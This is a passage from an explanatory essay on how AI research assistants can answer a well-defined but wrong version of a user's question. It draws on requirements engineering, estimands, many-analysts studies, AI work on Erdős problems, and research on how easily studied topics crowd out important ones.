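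The difficulty is deciding who sets the subject matter. Zave and Jackson want the engineers to be told what it is, but users rarely tell an assistant. If the assistant takes the subject from the wording of the request, the subject becomes phones and exams, which rules out the anti-bullying programme before anyone has considered it. A subject as wide as the welfare of children would rule out almost nothing. "What this school can do about bullying" is about right, but the assistant has to ask why at least once to reach it.

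Even a sensible boundary around the subject matter may have to move. Van Lamsweerde describes a car that releases its handbrake automatically when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver wants to set off. Air conditioning also makes the engine speed up, so on a hot day the brake could release when the driver doesn't want to set off. The handbrake's designers would have been wrong to leave air conditioning out of their subject matter, even though they would have had good reason to do so.

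Regev and Wegmann doubt that goals are the right place to look. In their view, people and organisations mostly try to keep things within tolerable limits, as a thermostat does, and their stated goals are only the visible part of this. On this account, the head teacher may mainly be trying to keep the parents' trust from slipping further, so a prompt and honest reply would be more valuable to her than a precise estimate of any effect. That is still an answer to a "why" question, though, so Regev and Wegmann's objection changes what a questioner should listen for more than it discredits the method.

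### Obstacles and other people's goals

First drafts of goals tend to be too optimistic. Van Lamsweerde defines an *obstacle* as a condition that could really occur and would defeat a goal, given the facts of the setting. To find obstacles, an engineer takes an assumption the plan depends on, supposes it is false, and works out what could cause that. The air conditioning is one obstacle found this way.

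A phone ban would work only if pupils gave up their phones, staff enforced the rule, and the bullying didn't just move elsewhere. Pupils could hand in an old phone and keep the one they use. Busy teachers might ignore the phones they see, and the messages might start at four o'clock instead of at lunch. Each of these can be checked in the school or looked up, and asking a research agent whether bans merely shift bullying into the evening would be far more useful than asking it about exam results.

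Goals can also conflict. A school can lock phones away all day and still let parents reach their children in an emergency, but only if someone answers the office telephone. Van Lamsweerde calls such goals *divergent*, meaning that they conflict only under a particular condition, and he considers this common in practice. The condition is worth finding because it often suggests the remedy, which here is to staff the telephone.

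Different people hold these goals. Some parents want phones gone, while others want to know that their child got on the bus. Teachers would have to enforce a ban, and pupils would have to live with it. The parents are the ones who are worried, but the head teacher makes the decision. If her deputy had typed the request, it would have come from someone who neither had that worry nor made the decision, and asking the deputy why might have revealed only that the head wanted it by Friday.

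Easterbrook lists "whose problem is it?" among the questions an analyst should ask. Van Lamsweerde suggests recording who holds each goal, and describes a 1995 procedure in which analysts identify everyone involved and what each would count as a win, set out the conflicts and their risks, and negotiate goals that all can accept. An assistant that talks to one person can't run that negotiation, but it can ask who will read the report and who will decide, and it can avoid assuming that everyone shares that person's preferences.

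### How often poor requirements sink projects

Writers on requirements have long justified their work with alarming figures, but the best known are a poor basis for any estimate, and researchers have criticised them heavily. They come from a 1995 survey by the Standish Group, a consultancy, and Van Lamsweerde repeats them in *Requirements Engineering in the Year 00*. The survey covered more than 8,000 projects at 350 American companies and reported that a third of the projects were never finished. Managers put about half of the blame on poor requirements.

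The NaPiRE surveys (short for "Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering") are better documented, and more than 40 researchers reviewed their design. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (2016) draws on answers from 228 companies in ten countries about the problems they meet, the causes, and whether projects fail as a result. *Supporting Defect Causal Analysis in Practice with Cross-Company Data* (2017) reports results from 74 organisations in Brazil. Of these, 31 (42%) named incomplete or hidden requirements among their most critical problems, and the same number named requirements that were too abstract. Communication problems also ranked near the top, which fits Kimball's diagnosis of his statisticians.

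A 2018 survey by the Project Management Institute covered more than software. *Req-Space* (2026) reports that 35% of the survey's respondents chose inaccurate requirements gathering as one of up to three main causes of project failure in their organisation.

All of these figures record respondents' opinions about what had gone wrong, and "the requirements were unclear" is a more comfortable explanation than "we built it badly". The surveys make it reasonable to believe that missing requirements are common and costly, but they don't show what share of projects fail because of them or whether asking why would have saved any.

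### Inferring what nobody asked for

A language model might be able to work out a user's unstated purpose from what the user does say. Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues tested something close to this in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026), using a system called LENS. They used transcripts of twelve interviews, each about an hour long, in which staff at eSentire, a cybersecurity company, described how they worked and what slowed them down.

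LENS uses Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, in two steps. The model first lists the requirements that people stated outright. It then uses that list, the transcript and a description of the company's software tools to infer *latent* requirements, meaning useful software that nobody had asked for. In one interview, a speaker asked for a single place to see how analysts were performing, and LENS also proposed automatic notes for one-to-one meetings and automatic screening of recorded calls.

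On the first step, LENS found every stated requirement the researchers had identified, but 27% of the items on its list were not stated requirements. Two-thirds of these errors came from people mentioning that they did a task by hand, which the model treated as a request to automate it, despite instructions not to. These results come from the best of four randomness settings, and at the worst setting 59% of the list was wrong.

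The second step produced 104 latent requirements. Two experts at the company, neither of them an author, judged whether each would save time compared with doing the task by hand. On average they thought that 75% would, that 14.5% would save no time or lose it, and that the rest were uncertain. Their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). One expert expected 57% of the requirements to save a lot of time, while the other expected 27% to. In about half of their comments the experts complained of missing technical detail, and in 16% they pointed out that the company's tools couldn't do what LENS proposed.

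The results are encouraging, but the study was very small, with one company, one model and two judges. Nobody built the proposed software, so the time savings are guesses. No human analyst read the same transcripts for comparison, and the study didn't measure how many latent needs LENS missed.

LENS also had an easier task than the head teacher's assistant would. It had nearly 9,000 words per interview about people's work and its frustrations, while her assistant has one sentence about phones and exams. It was looking for new features, which answer "how", whereas the assistant needs the answer to "why". The false alarms suggest that if the assistant guesses, it could infer a purpose she doesn't have. If she mentions in passing that parents have been writing to her, she may want help with the reply, or she may only be explaining why she is short of time. Sivakumar and colleagues recommend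 treating inferred requirements as ideas to discuss with the people concerned, and an inferred purpose calls for at least as much caution.

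## Turning a concern into a question that can be answered

One question in the head teacher's goal tree was whether phone bans reduce bullying or distress among pupils the same age as hers. To research it, an assistant has to decide what counts as bullying, which pupils to study, what to compare a ban with, when to measure and how good a study has to be. It makes these decisions even if it doesn't mention them, and any of them can take the research away from what the parents wrote about.

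### Where an answerable version can drift

The outcome is the most obvious part of the question to define. "Bullying" could mean incidents in the school's records, pupils' answers to an anonymous survey, or complaints from parents, and these can move in opposite directions. If the school announces a ban along with a promise to take bullying seriously, more pupils may report it, so the records could look worse in a year when bullying fell. Distress is harder to measure, and an assistant might settle for a related measure that schools already record, such as absences.

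The choice of population matters because the letters are about particular children, perhaps a dozen in a school of a thousand. An average over all pupils could improve because mild teasing became rarer, even if nothing changed for those dozen. The assistant would also need a reason to think the findings carry over if most studies covered sixteen-year-olds and the letters came from parents of eleven-year-olds.

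A study of phone bans will normally compare schools that have one with schools that don't, but the head teacher needs to compare a ban with her actual alternatives. Her school may already keep phones out of sight during lessons, in which case she needs to know what a stricter rule would add. She could also spend the same staff time on an anti-bullying programme, which might be the better choice even if a ban is better than doing nothing.

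The period includes both how long after the ban a study collects its data and which hours of the day the data cover. A survey in the first term might coincide with strict enforcement that later fades. A survey limited to the school day will miss messages sent in the evening.

The last choice is what level of evidence to accept, and it can change the question without anyone noticing. If the assistant accepts only randomised trials, and the few trials of phone bans measured exam marks, it will end up answering a question about marks. Accepting any evidence at all would bring in plenty of material on bullying, much of it too weak to act on. The head teacher has letters to answer soon, so fairly good evidence about bullying would probably help her more than excellent evidence about marks, provided the assistant made the difference in quality clear.

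### Naming the quantity

Together, these choices should define what social scientists call the *estimand*, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, defined before anyone chooses a method. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021), in *What Is Your Estimand?*, argue that researchers should be able to state the estimand of every quantitative study in terms that make sense outside any statistical model. They divide the work into three steps. Researchers first set a *theoretical estimand*, the quantity they would like to know. They then link it to an *empirical estimand*, a quantity they could learn from data, and state the assumptions that connect the two. The third step is to estimate the empirical estimand.

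For the head teacher, let *Y*ᵢ(1) be 1 if pupil *i* would suffer bullying in a typical week next year with a ban, and 0 if not. Let *Y*ᵢ(0) be the same thing without a ban. Her theoretical estimand is the average difference over the *N* pupils in her school:

(1/*N*) Σ [*Y*ᵢ(1) − *Y*ᵢ(0)].

Nobody can observe this directly, because next year the school will either have a ban or not. A researcher might instead compare weekly bullying at schools with and without bans that have similar pupils. The difference between the two groups is the empirical estimand. It equals the theoretical one only if both groups would have had the same amount of bullying without any bans, and if her pupils would respond to a ban as pupils at the other schools did. The first assumption fails if schools tend to ban phones because bullying has become serious, and the comparison could then make a useful ban look harmful.

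Either link can be weak on its own. A weak link between the theoretical and the empirical estimand is a problem of evidence, and a good research report will usually discuss it. A weak link between the head teacher's concern and the theoretical estimand is Kimball's error of the third kind, and better statistics can't fix it. Lundberg and colleagues tie the theoretical estimand to a scientific theory, but a user with a decision to make needs it tied to that decision.

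Defining an estimand doesn't make it relevant. "The average effect of a whole-day ban on exam marks at sixteen" is well defined, but writing it down makes it easier to see that it doesn't address the concern about bullying.

### Answering an easier question unawares

Taylor's librarians met people who recast their questions to suit the library, and some of those people must have known they were doing it. Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, describe a version that happens without the person noticing, which they call *attribute substitution*. Someone who has to judge one thing (the target attribute) judges another that comes to mind more easily (the heuristic attribute), and takes the result as an answer to the original question. Kahneman and Frederick expect this when the target attribute is hard to access, a related attribute is easy to access, and the person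 doesn't reject the substitution through more deliberate thinking.

One of their examples is a survey that asked students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had been on in the past month. When the happiness question came first, the answers were almost uncorrelated. When the dating question came first, the correlation was 0.66. Students who had just been asked about dating had apparently used that answer to judge their lives as a whole.

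The question about phones in schools meets the first two conditions, because it is hard to know what would help these particular children, while exam marks are familiar, numerical and easy to find. The head teacher may have replaced the harder question with the easier one before she typed anything, and an assistant can make another substitution when it turns "bullying" into "recorded incidents". Kahneman and Frederick's theory is about human intuition, so it is not evidence about what happens inside a language model. But it describes the result well, which is a confident answer with no sign that the question has changed.

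A correct answer can miss the concern entirely, as some invented figures show. Suppose excellent studies correctly find that a ban raises the mean exam mark at a school like hers from 60 to 61. The answer to "does banning phones raise exam results?" is then yes. But suppose also that the school has 1,000 pupils, and that 120 of them are bullied in a typical week both before and after the ban.

Even a question about bullying could have missed this. Suppose 8% of pupils were bullied mainly during the school day and 4% mainly in the evening, and the ban moved half of the daytime bullying to the evening. A survey limited to school hours would show that bullying had halved, from 8% to 4%, but the evening figure would have risen to 8%, leaving the total at 12%. Parents whose children come home distressed would probably care about the total.

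### Would any finding change what she does?

A research assistant can catch many of these mismatches before starting the research by listing the plausible findings and what the user would do after each one. If the user would do the same thing in every case, the question is the wrong one for that decision.

| Question | Possible finding | What the head teacher would do |
|---|---|---|
| Do bans raise exam marks? | The mean rises from 60 to 61 | Look for a response to the bullying |
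| | The mean stays at 60 | Look for a response to the bullying |
| | The mean falls to 59 | Look for a response to the bullying |
| Do bans reduce bullying, including in the evening? | The weekly share falls from 12% to 6% | Introduce a ban |
| | The share stays at 12% | Leave phones alone and start an anti-bullying programme |
| | The share rises to 14% | Leave phones alone and start an anti-bullying programme |

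The second question passes although two of its findings lead to the same action. One finding that would change her mind is enough.

Decision analysts measure this as the *value of information*. Let *U*(*a*) be how good the head teacher expects an action *a* to be, given what she knows now. Let *U*(*a* | *f*) be how good she would expect it to be after learning a finding *f*, and *P*(*f*) the probability of that finding. The value of the research is

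*V* = Σ *P*(*f*) max *U*(*a* | *f*) − max *U*(*a*).

The sum covers every possible finding, and each "max" picks the best action available. If the same action is best after every finding, the two terms are equal and *V* is zero.

Suppose for simplicity that she is only deciding whether to ban phones. She thinks there is a 30% chance that a ban would cut weekly bullying from 12% to 6% and a 70% chance that it would do nothing. She also thinks a ban is worth the trouble of enforcing only if it cuts bullying by more than two percentage points. Without research, she expects a cut of 1.8 points (30% of 6), so she wouldn't introduce a ban. If research could tell her for certain whether a ban would work, she would introduce it only if it would, for a net gain of four points. Her average gain from knowing is 30% of that, or 1.2 points, which is as valuable to her as sparing 12 pupils a week in a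 school of 1,000. An answer to the exam question would be worth nothing to her, given the findings in the table.

The list should contain findings that real studies could produce. If the best available evidence could show only that a ban would leave weekly bullying between 5% and 15%, reading it might not change what she does, and checking her own school's records would be a better use of her time. The list should also include side effects large enough to matter. A fall of ten marks would probably put her off a ban, so the report should cover exam results if anyone has reason to expect a fall that large.

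The test requires knowing the user's options, which a short request seldom lists. It also relies on people predicting their own reactions, which they do imperfectly. It doesn't apply to someone who is simply curious about phones and exams, because the answer wouldn't change a decision.

### Many analysts, one question

Even after someone has settled on a question, its wording can leave a lot open. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams, 61 analysts in all, the same data and asked them all whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and every referee they had played under in their careers. Two people had rated the players' skin tone from photographs, where these were available.

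The teams reported their results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Their estimates ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in the expected direction and nine did not find a significant effect. Together, the teams used 21 different sets of control variables. The analysts' expertise, prior beliefs and peer ratings of their work did little to explain the differences in their results.

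Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) argued in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* that the teams' results differed mainly because the research question was unclear, so the teams interpreted it differently and built different analyses. When Auspurg and Brüderl reanalysed the data with a clear question and a precisely defined estimand, the results varied only within a narrow range.

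The wording leaves room for this. Silberzahn and colleagues describe the question sometimes as whether referees are more likely to *give* dark-skinned players red cards, and sometimes as whether those players are more likely to *receive* them. Suppose, for illustration, that dark-skinned players were more often defenders and that defenders committed more serious fouls. They would then receive more red cards even from fair referees. An analyst describing the gap should not adjust for playing position, while an analyst looking for bias probably should. Both could do excellent work and get different numbers. As the organisers acknowledged, the data could not identify causes, so neither analysis could settle the question of bias.

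A larger study produced a similar spread of results and a similar argument. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 161 researchers in 73 teams to use the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Their results ranged from large negative to large positive effects.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, replied that the teams had tested several hypotheses. The data contained two measures of immigration (four counting alternative sources) and six of support for policy, covering jobs, healthcare, pensions, unemployment, redistribution and housing. Some models compared countries with one another, and others followed the same countries over time. Engzell thought it would have been remarkable if the results had *not* varied. He also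 pointed out that most of them lay in a narrow range around zero, and that much of the variation was between results from the same team.

In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) agreed wholeheartedly on the need to specify hypotheses carefully. They had wanted to reproduce a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. A research agent given a one-line request is in roughly the same situation.

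An unclear question may not fully explain why teams' results differ, though. Breznau and colleagues recorded the choices each team made in designing its tests, and those choices accounted for very little of the variation. The choices would probably have accounted for more if the spread came mainly from teams picking different outcomes or comparisons. The reanalysis of the red-card data is stronger evidence that a clear estimand narrows results, but it doesn't show that the original 29 teams would have agreed on an estimand.

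Neither study involved AI, but the lesson still applies fairly directly to an agent's report, because a single report resembles the work of a single team. When an agent reports that studies of phone bans "disagree", the studies may have measured different things, and an average of their results may not answer anyone's question.

### The Erdős problems

In social science it is hard to tell whether the problem with an answer is a misread question or weak data. This is easier in mathematics, where experts can establish that a proof is correct and then ask separately whether it proves what someone wanted to know.

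The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, and in 2023 Thomas Bloom launched a website that collects them. In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind gave the 700 problems still marked open there to Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Gemini Deep Think. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. Aletheia's checking step narrowed the 700 responses to 212 that might be correct, which human mathematicians then examined. They set aside 12 as ambiguous, often because the problem was open-ended, and graded the other 200.

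| Verdict | Solutions | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but missed what Erdős meant | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and answered the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 technically correct solutions, 50 answered a version of the problem that Erdős did not intend, and many of those versions were trivial. Of the 13 that addressed the intended problem, eight were for problems already solved in the literature and five seemed to be new.

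Feng and colleagues traced most of the subtler misreadings to definitions. Bloom's site explains its conventions for technical terms, but nobody had given them to Aletheia, so it often used a different, equally valid meaning. For example, mathematicians call two operations "convolution", and Aletheia might use the wrong one. Other problems were missing a condition, either because someone had dropped it when copying them or because Erdős had never written it down. The team spent longest checking whether the solutions addressed the intended problems and whether they were already in the literature.

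A mathematical problem that has lost a condition is often easier, so an agent is more likely to solve it, and misstated problems are over-represented among the correct solutions. The four-in-five figure therefore doesn't mean that AI misreads four-fifths of mathematical questions. But the same selection may happen elsewhere. If an agent tries several readings of a request and keeps the one it can answer well, it will tend to keep the easy one, even if nobody prefers the easy question.

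The error in Problem 75 goes back to Erdős himself. The problem concerns infinite networks of points that need a huge number of colours if no two linked points may share one, even though every finite piece contains a large set of points with no links between them. The website had copied it accurately from a paper Erdős published in 1995, but he had left out a condition there, though he had stated the problem correctly elsewhere. In a stronger version of the problem, the missing condition limits how many points the whole network can have. Another of Google's models proved that version as written by building a network with more points than the limit would have allowed. The proof needed some repair, but checking its logic would not have exposed the missing condition, which was found by outside experts who knew the subject.

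In problem 728, people noticed that something was missing from the question, and the AI then supplied it. Erdős and three co-authors had asked how large the gap *a* + *b* − *n* can be when *a*! *b*! divides *n*! (*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where *n*! means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Read literally, the question has a trivial answer, because if *a* equals *n*, the two expressions are identical, so the division always works and the gap is *b*, which can be any size. The problem is interesting only with extra restrictions, and the website's wording left it unclear which ones Erdős wanted.

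According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026), Kevin Barreto announced a proof of one version of the problem on 4 January 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied the argument, and Harmonic's system Aristotle had turned it into a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People on the website's forum discussed what Erdős had probably meant and agreed that this was only a partial result. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version they had identified. The extension worked, and Aristotle produced the new proof on 6 January. In this version, *a* and *b* must both stay clearly below *n*, and the proof shows that the gap can still grow in proportion to the logarithm of *n*, with any constant of proportionality.

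The computer had checked both proofs, so the checks could not show which version mattered. A central theme of *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, is that a verified proof doesn't by itself establish that the formal statement captures the intended problem. Barreto confirmed that no human had contributed a mathematical observation to the second proof. People had contributed the question, and once they had settled it, the answer took about a day.

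*Formal Conjectures* (2026), Google DeepMind's collection of formally stated problems, sorts such mismatches by where they begin. A clear statement may be translated wrongly into Lean, the original may leave out a detail, or it may not say what its author intended. The maintainers have fixed 291 mismatches so far. They regularly run automated provers on the collection and inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs by hand, mostly finding statements that need correcting. A surprisingly easy success is therefore a reason to reread the question. That warning is less useful outside mathematics, where a report on exam results looks no easier than a report on bullying.

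The AI systems in these cases were much weaker at mathematics than today's. The DeepMind team estimated that none of its five new solutions would have made a research paper on its own. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists later results, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026. In November, L. Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis and released the proof in Lean. The hypothesis is a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

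The literal problem can still differ from the intended one. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. According to *Formal Conjectures*, this establishes two of the four alternatives in the official statement of a million-dollar prize problem. But Liu says the version with a force is less interesting and expected to be much easier, and reports a dispute over whether the formal statement captures the informal one. Two months later, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof, made with heavy use of AI, that the equations can break down without any outside force, but they had not released its numerical part when Liu wrote.

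## How easily studied questions crowd out important ones in science

AI proved the easier version of the Navier–Stokes result first, and mathematicians could see that it was easier. In most sciences, the difference is harder to see. Researchers choose questions partly because they already have the data, the equipment or a cheap way to run the study. Over decades, those choices produce a literature that covers some questions heavily and others hardly at all.

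A research assistant draws on this literature. If a thousand papers measured pupils' exam results and a dozen measured bullying after school, a search about phones in schools would return mostly papers on exam results, although nobody had decided that exams mattered more. This can happen even when the assistant understands the request correctly. There is good evidence that the literature is uneven, but how strongly this affects deep research agents has to be inferred.

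### The streetlight effect

In an old joke, a man looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which perfectly rational people do much the same, even with accurate data.

The people in the model choose among projects with low, medium or high payoffs. They know how common each kind is, but not which project is which. They choose twice, and after the first round everyone learns the payoff of every project anyone tried. If several people pick the same project, each gets the full payoff.

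In one of the paper's examples, five people choose among five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15, so an untried project is worth 3.6 on average. With no data to guide them, the five people each try a different project in the first round. They have a 67% chance of finding one worth 15, which they can all choose in the second round. Each person can expect a total of about 14.6 over the two rounds.

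Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project yields 6. Choosing it twice yields 12. Someone who tries an unknown project alone can expect 3.6 in the first round and 7.8 in the second (a 20% chance of 15, and otherwise the safe 6), for a total of 11.4. Everyone therefore chooses the safe project both times. They each end up with 12 instead of 14.6, and nobody finds a project that yields 15. If all five had explored anyway, they would have averaged almost 15. The group does worse because each person ignores what the others would learn from a risky choice.

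Hoelzemann and colleagues then tested the model in an online experiment with 180 people. Groups of five searched five mountains for topazes, rubies and diamonds, over 720 rounds in all. When the game revealed the location of a ruby, the middle prize, groups earned about 5% less than groups with no information. In rounds that contained a diamond, they were 56% less likely to find one. Revealing a topaz made no significant difference, and revealing a diamond helped a lot. The harm from revealing a ruby shrank when fewer players could profit from the same mountain, and disappeared when only one could.

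The third part of the study concerns the search for genes that cause disease. Tangier disease leaves people with very little HDL cholesterol in their blood. In 1982 researchers found a moderate link to a gene called APOA1, which drew attention for years, and they identified the real cause, ABCA1, only in 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, which affects the colon, found no similarly promising lead. Researchers searched more widely and found the gene responsible in 1991. The two diseases had received a similar number of publications.

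Hoelzemann and colleagues looked for this pattern across thousands of diseases. They found that diseases whose best genetic lead by 2000 was middling were less likely to have a later breakthrough than diseases with only weak leads. In the paper's basic comparison, the difference was 11 percentage points and the average delay was 1.7 years, but its summary gives 16 points and nearly three years.

Difficult diseases might simply have more middling leads. To check, the team used the fact that researchers tend to study a human gene earlier if laboratory mice have a version of it, because experiments on mice are cheaper. Chance largely determines whether these genes turn out to be middling leads for a particular disease, and diseases where more of them did still had later breakthroughs. A remaining weakness is that the database score used to separate middling genes from breakthroughs depends partly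 on how many sources support the link between gene and disease, so it reflects attention as well as importance.

### Why researchers ignore some genes

In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) examined why some genes are studied more than others. They collected 430 physical, chemical and biological features of human genes, such as their length and how much of their product various tissues contain. A statistical model using only these features predicted fairly well how many papers there were about each gene (a rank correlation of 0.64, where 1 is perfect). Fifteen of the features accounted for almost all of this accuracy, and scientists had already suspected each of them of making a gene easier or harder to study with traditional methods. Adding data on how much had been published about related genes in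 other species raised the correlation to 0.87.

Funding followed the same pattern. A similar model predicted how much the US National Institutes of Health spent on research into each gene, with a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 pieces of information about the genes' known links to disease raised the correlation only to 0.73. With the disease information alone, the correlation was 0.43.

Early attention also lasts. The 16% of genes that researchers had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. This is partly rational, because the most studied genes were three to five times more likely than the least studied to show genetic signs of importance, but they received 13 times as much attention.

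Researchers still favor well-known genes, even though a single experiment can now measure nearly every gene at once. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, examined 148 studies that compared the activity of nearly every gene under different conditions. Together, the studies flagged 18,295 genes, but only 161 appeared in their titles or abstracts. No abstract has room for thousands of genes, but the 161 that researchers chose to name were far better known than the rest. Later papers that cited these studies also focused mostly on well-known genes. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* describes the same tendency during the pandemic, when researchers passed over genes that large experiments had linked to the disease unless those genes were already well studied.

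Richardson and colleagues found that since 2001, papers focused on less popular genes have typically collected more citations, so the fear of going uncited, which could explain scientists' caution, seems out of date. The finding may somewhat overstate the benefit of choosing an obscure gene, because scientists might publish on one only when the result is striking. For the large experiments themselves, naming an obscure gene made no significant difference to citations.

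An assistant that reads only titles and abstracts will find the 161 genes and miss the other 18,134, even though the experiments flagged them all. The results are public, but they are in data files that a search for papers may not cover.

### What patients want researchers to study

It is hard to say who has the underlying concern in research on genes, but in medicine researchers can ask patients. In *Relation between agendas of the research community and the research consumer*, Tallon and colleagues (2000) found that 59% of studies on osteoarthritis of the knee were about drugs and 26% were about surgery. They also surveyed people who would use the research. Of the 67 respondents, 36% ranked knee replacement as their top research priority and 21% chose education and advice.

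The survey was small, and knee replacement is a form of surgery, which researchers were already studying. Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015) made a broader comparison in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*. They used priority lists from 14 British partnerships, in which patients, carers and clinicians had agreed on the most important unanswered questions about conditions such as asthma, stroke and schizophrenia. They compared the treatments on those lists with those in a sample of registered trials from roughly the same years. The table gives the corrected figures they published later in 2015.

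| Type of treatment | Patients' and clinicians' priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biologicals | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | 31% | 11% |
| Education, psychological and physical therapies, exercise, diet, social care and others | 59% | 32% | 3% |

Drug companies naturally test drugs, so the middle two columns make the fairer comparison, and the gap there is smaller but still large. Crowe and colleagues suggest two reasons besides commercial interest. Some questions may never occur to researchers. The head of a British respiratory research group thought breathing exercises for asthma would never have come up without the patients, and a trial of the exercises later received funding. Drug trials are also usually easier to design, run and interpret than trials of psychological therapy or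 a new way of organising care.

The figures probably exaggerate the mismatch, though. The partnerships removed any question that a recent evidence review had already settled. If researchers have answered more questions about drugs, fewer drug questions would be left to list, even if patients cared about drugs just as much. Some questions about care also suit other methods better than a registered trial. Even so, a similar mismatch appears outside these partnerships. *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent*, a review of research on kidney patients on or nearing dialysis, found that only about 20% of studies addressed any of the patients' top ten priorities.

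Who picks the question also seems to matter. Crowe and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of British trials. When funders waited for researchers to propose trials, they got mainly drug trials, mostly in cancer and heart disease. The trials covered far more kinds of treatment and illness when health departments decided what they needed to know and then invited proposals.

### AI tools and the range of science

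AI could widen this uneven search or narrow it further. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), the largest study so far, found narrowing. It analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, about 311,000 of which used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers, received 4.84 times more citations and led their first project 1.37 years sooner.

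To measure the range of topics, the team used a language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then took batches of papers and found the distance from the average point to the farthest paper:

*KE* = max ‖*p*ᵢ − *c*‖,

where *p*ᵢ is the position of paper *i*, *c* is the average position, and *KE* stands for "knowledge extent". For papers that used AI, the median extent was 4.63% smaller than for papers that didn't. Papers that built on the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often, as if many people were working separately on the same popular subject.

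Hao and colleagues checked several explanations for where scientists use AI. A topic's popularity and funding had almost nothing to do with it, while the amount of available data mattered a lot. In their preprint, they called this working "under the lamp post".

The abstract's claim that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics studied goes further than the comparison allows. AI papers can cover a narrower range of topics than other papers without narrowing science as a whole, and the authors acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause. Most of the study period also came before today's language models. But *When AI Meets Science* (2026) found a similar pattern using a different measure. In most fields, the five most common topics made up a share about 20 percentage points higher among papers that used AI than among papers that didn't.

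AI can also provide information about a whole field at once. In July 2021 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold gave biologists predicted shapes for hundreds of thousands of proteins, whether or not anyone had found them interesting. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. Drug developers have not made a similar shift so far. The growth in basic research fits the gem experiment, where the trouble came from information about a single middling option. For the same reason, Hoelzemann and colleagues recommend "floodlights", data that cover the entire field.

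More capable AI might also change this pattern. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises economic models by Gans in which modestly capable AI keeps scientists in familiar areas by making work there easier, while sufficiently capable AI leads them to venture further. These results are theoretical and don't show whether today's AI is capable enough to have the second effect.

### What research agents propose when they choose

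Those studies are about scientists using AI, whereas Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, had AI agents propose the research ideas. They gave the agents sets of five related papers and asked for a new idea, collecting 219,655 ideas across 155 research areas. The instructions strongly emphasized novelty, and one agent's prompt asked for something "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

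The team compared the AI ideas with human papers by measuring distances much as Hao and colleagues did. Within a research area, the AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers. They were also closer to the five papers the agent had started from, at an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five. The AI ideas covered 28.5% of the field's most common keywords from the following year, while the later human papers covered 36.5%.

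The design probably explains part of the gap in distance. A human paper can cite one of the five starting papers in passing and be about something else, whereas each agent started with all five, even though its instructions were to look beyond them. Four of the five models were also small, but using a larger model may not help, because the ideas from GPT-5.4, the exception, were the most concentrated of all. Asking for novelty was not enough either. The agent with the most emphatic prompt moved furthest from its starting papers, but it covered fewer of the next year's keywords than an agent with no search tool.

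Users of a deep research agent seldom want a novel idea, so the agent can stay close to the papers it starts from, as long as they are about the right thing. For the head teacher, a first batch of studies on exam results would be about the wrong thing.

Solving problems and choosing them are different skills, and most tests measure only the first. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 unsolved Erdős problems that Bloom had picked for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved two in the main test, and the other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that people admired Erdős as much for his questions as for his theorems.

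### Good reasons to study what is easy

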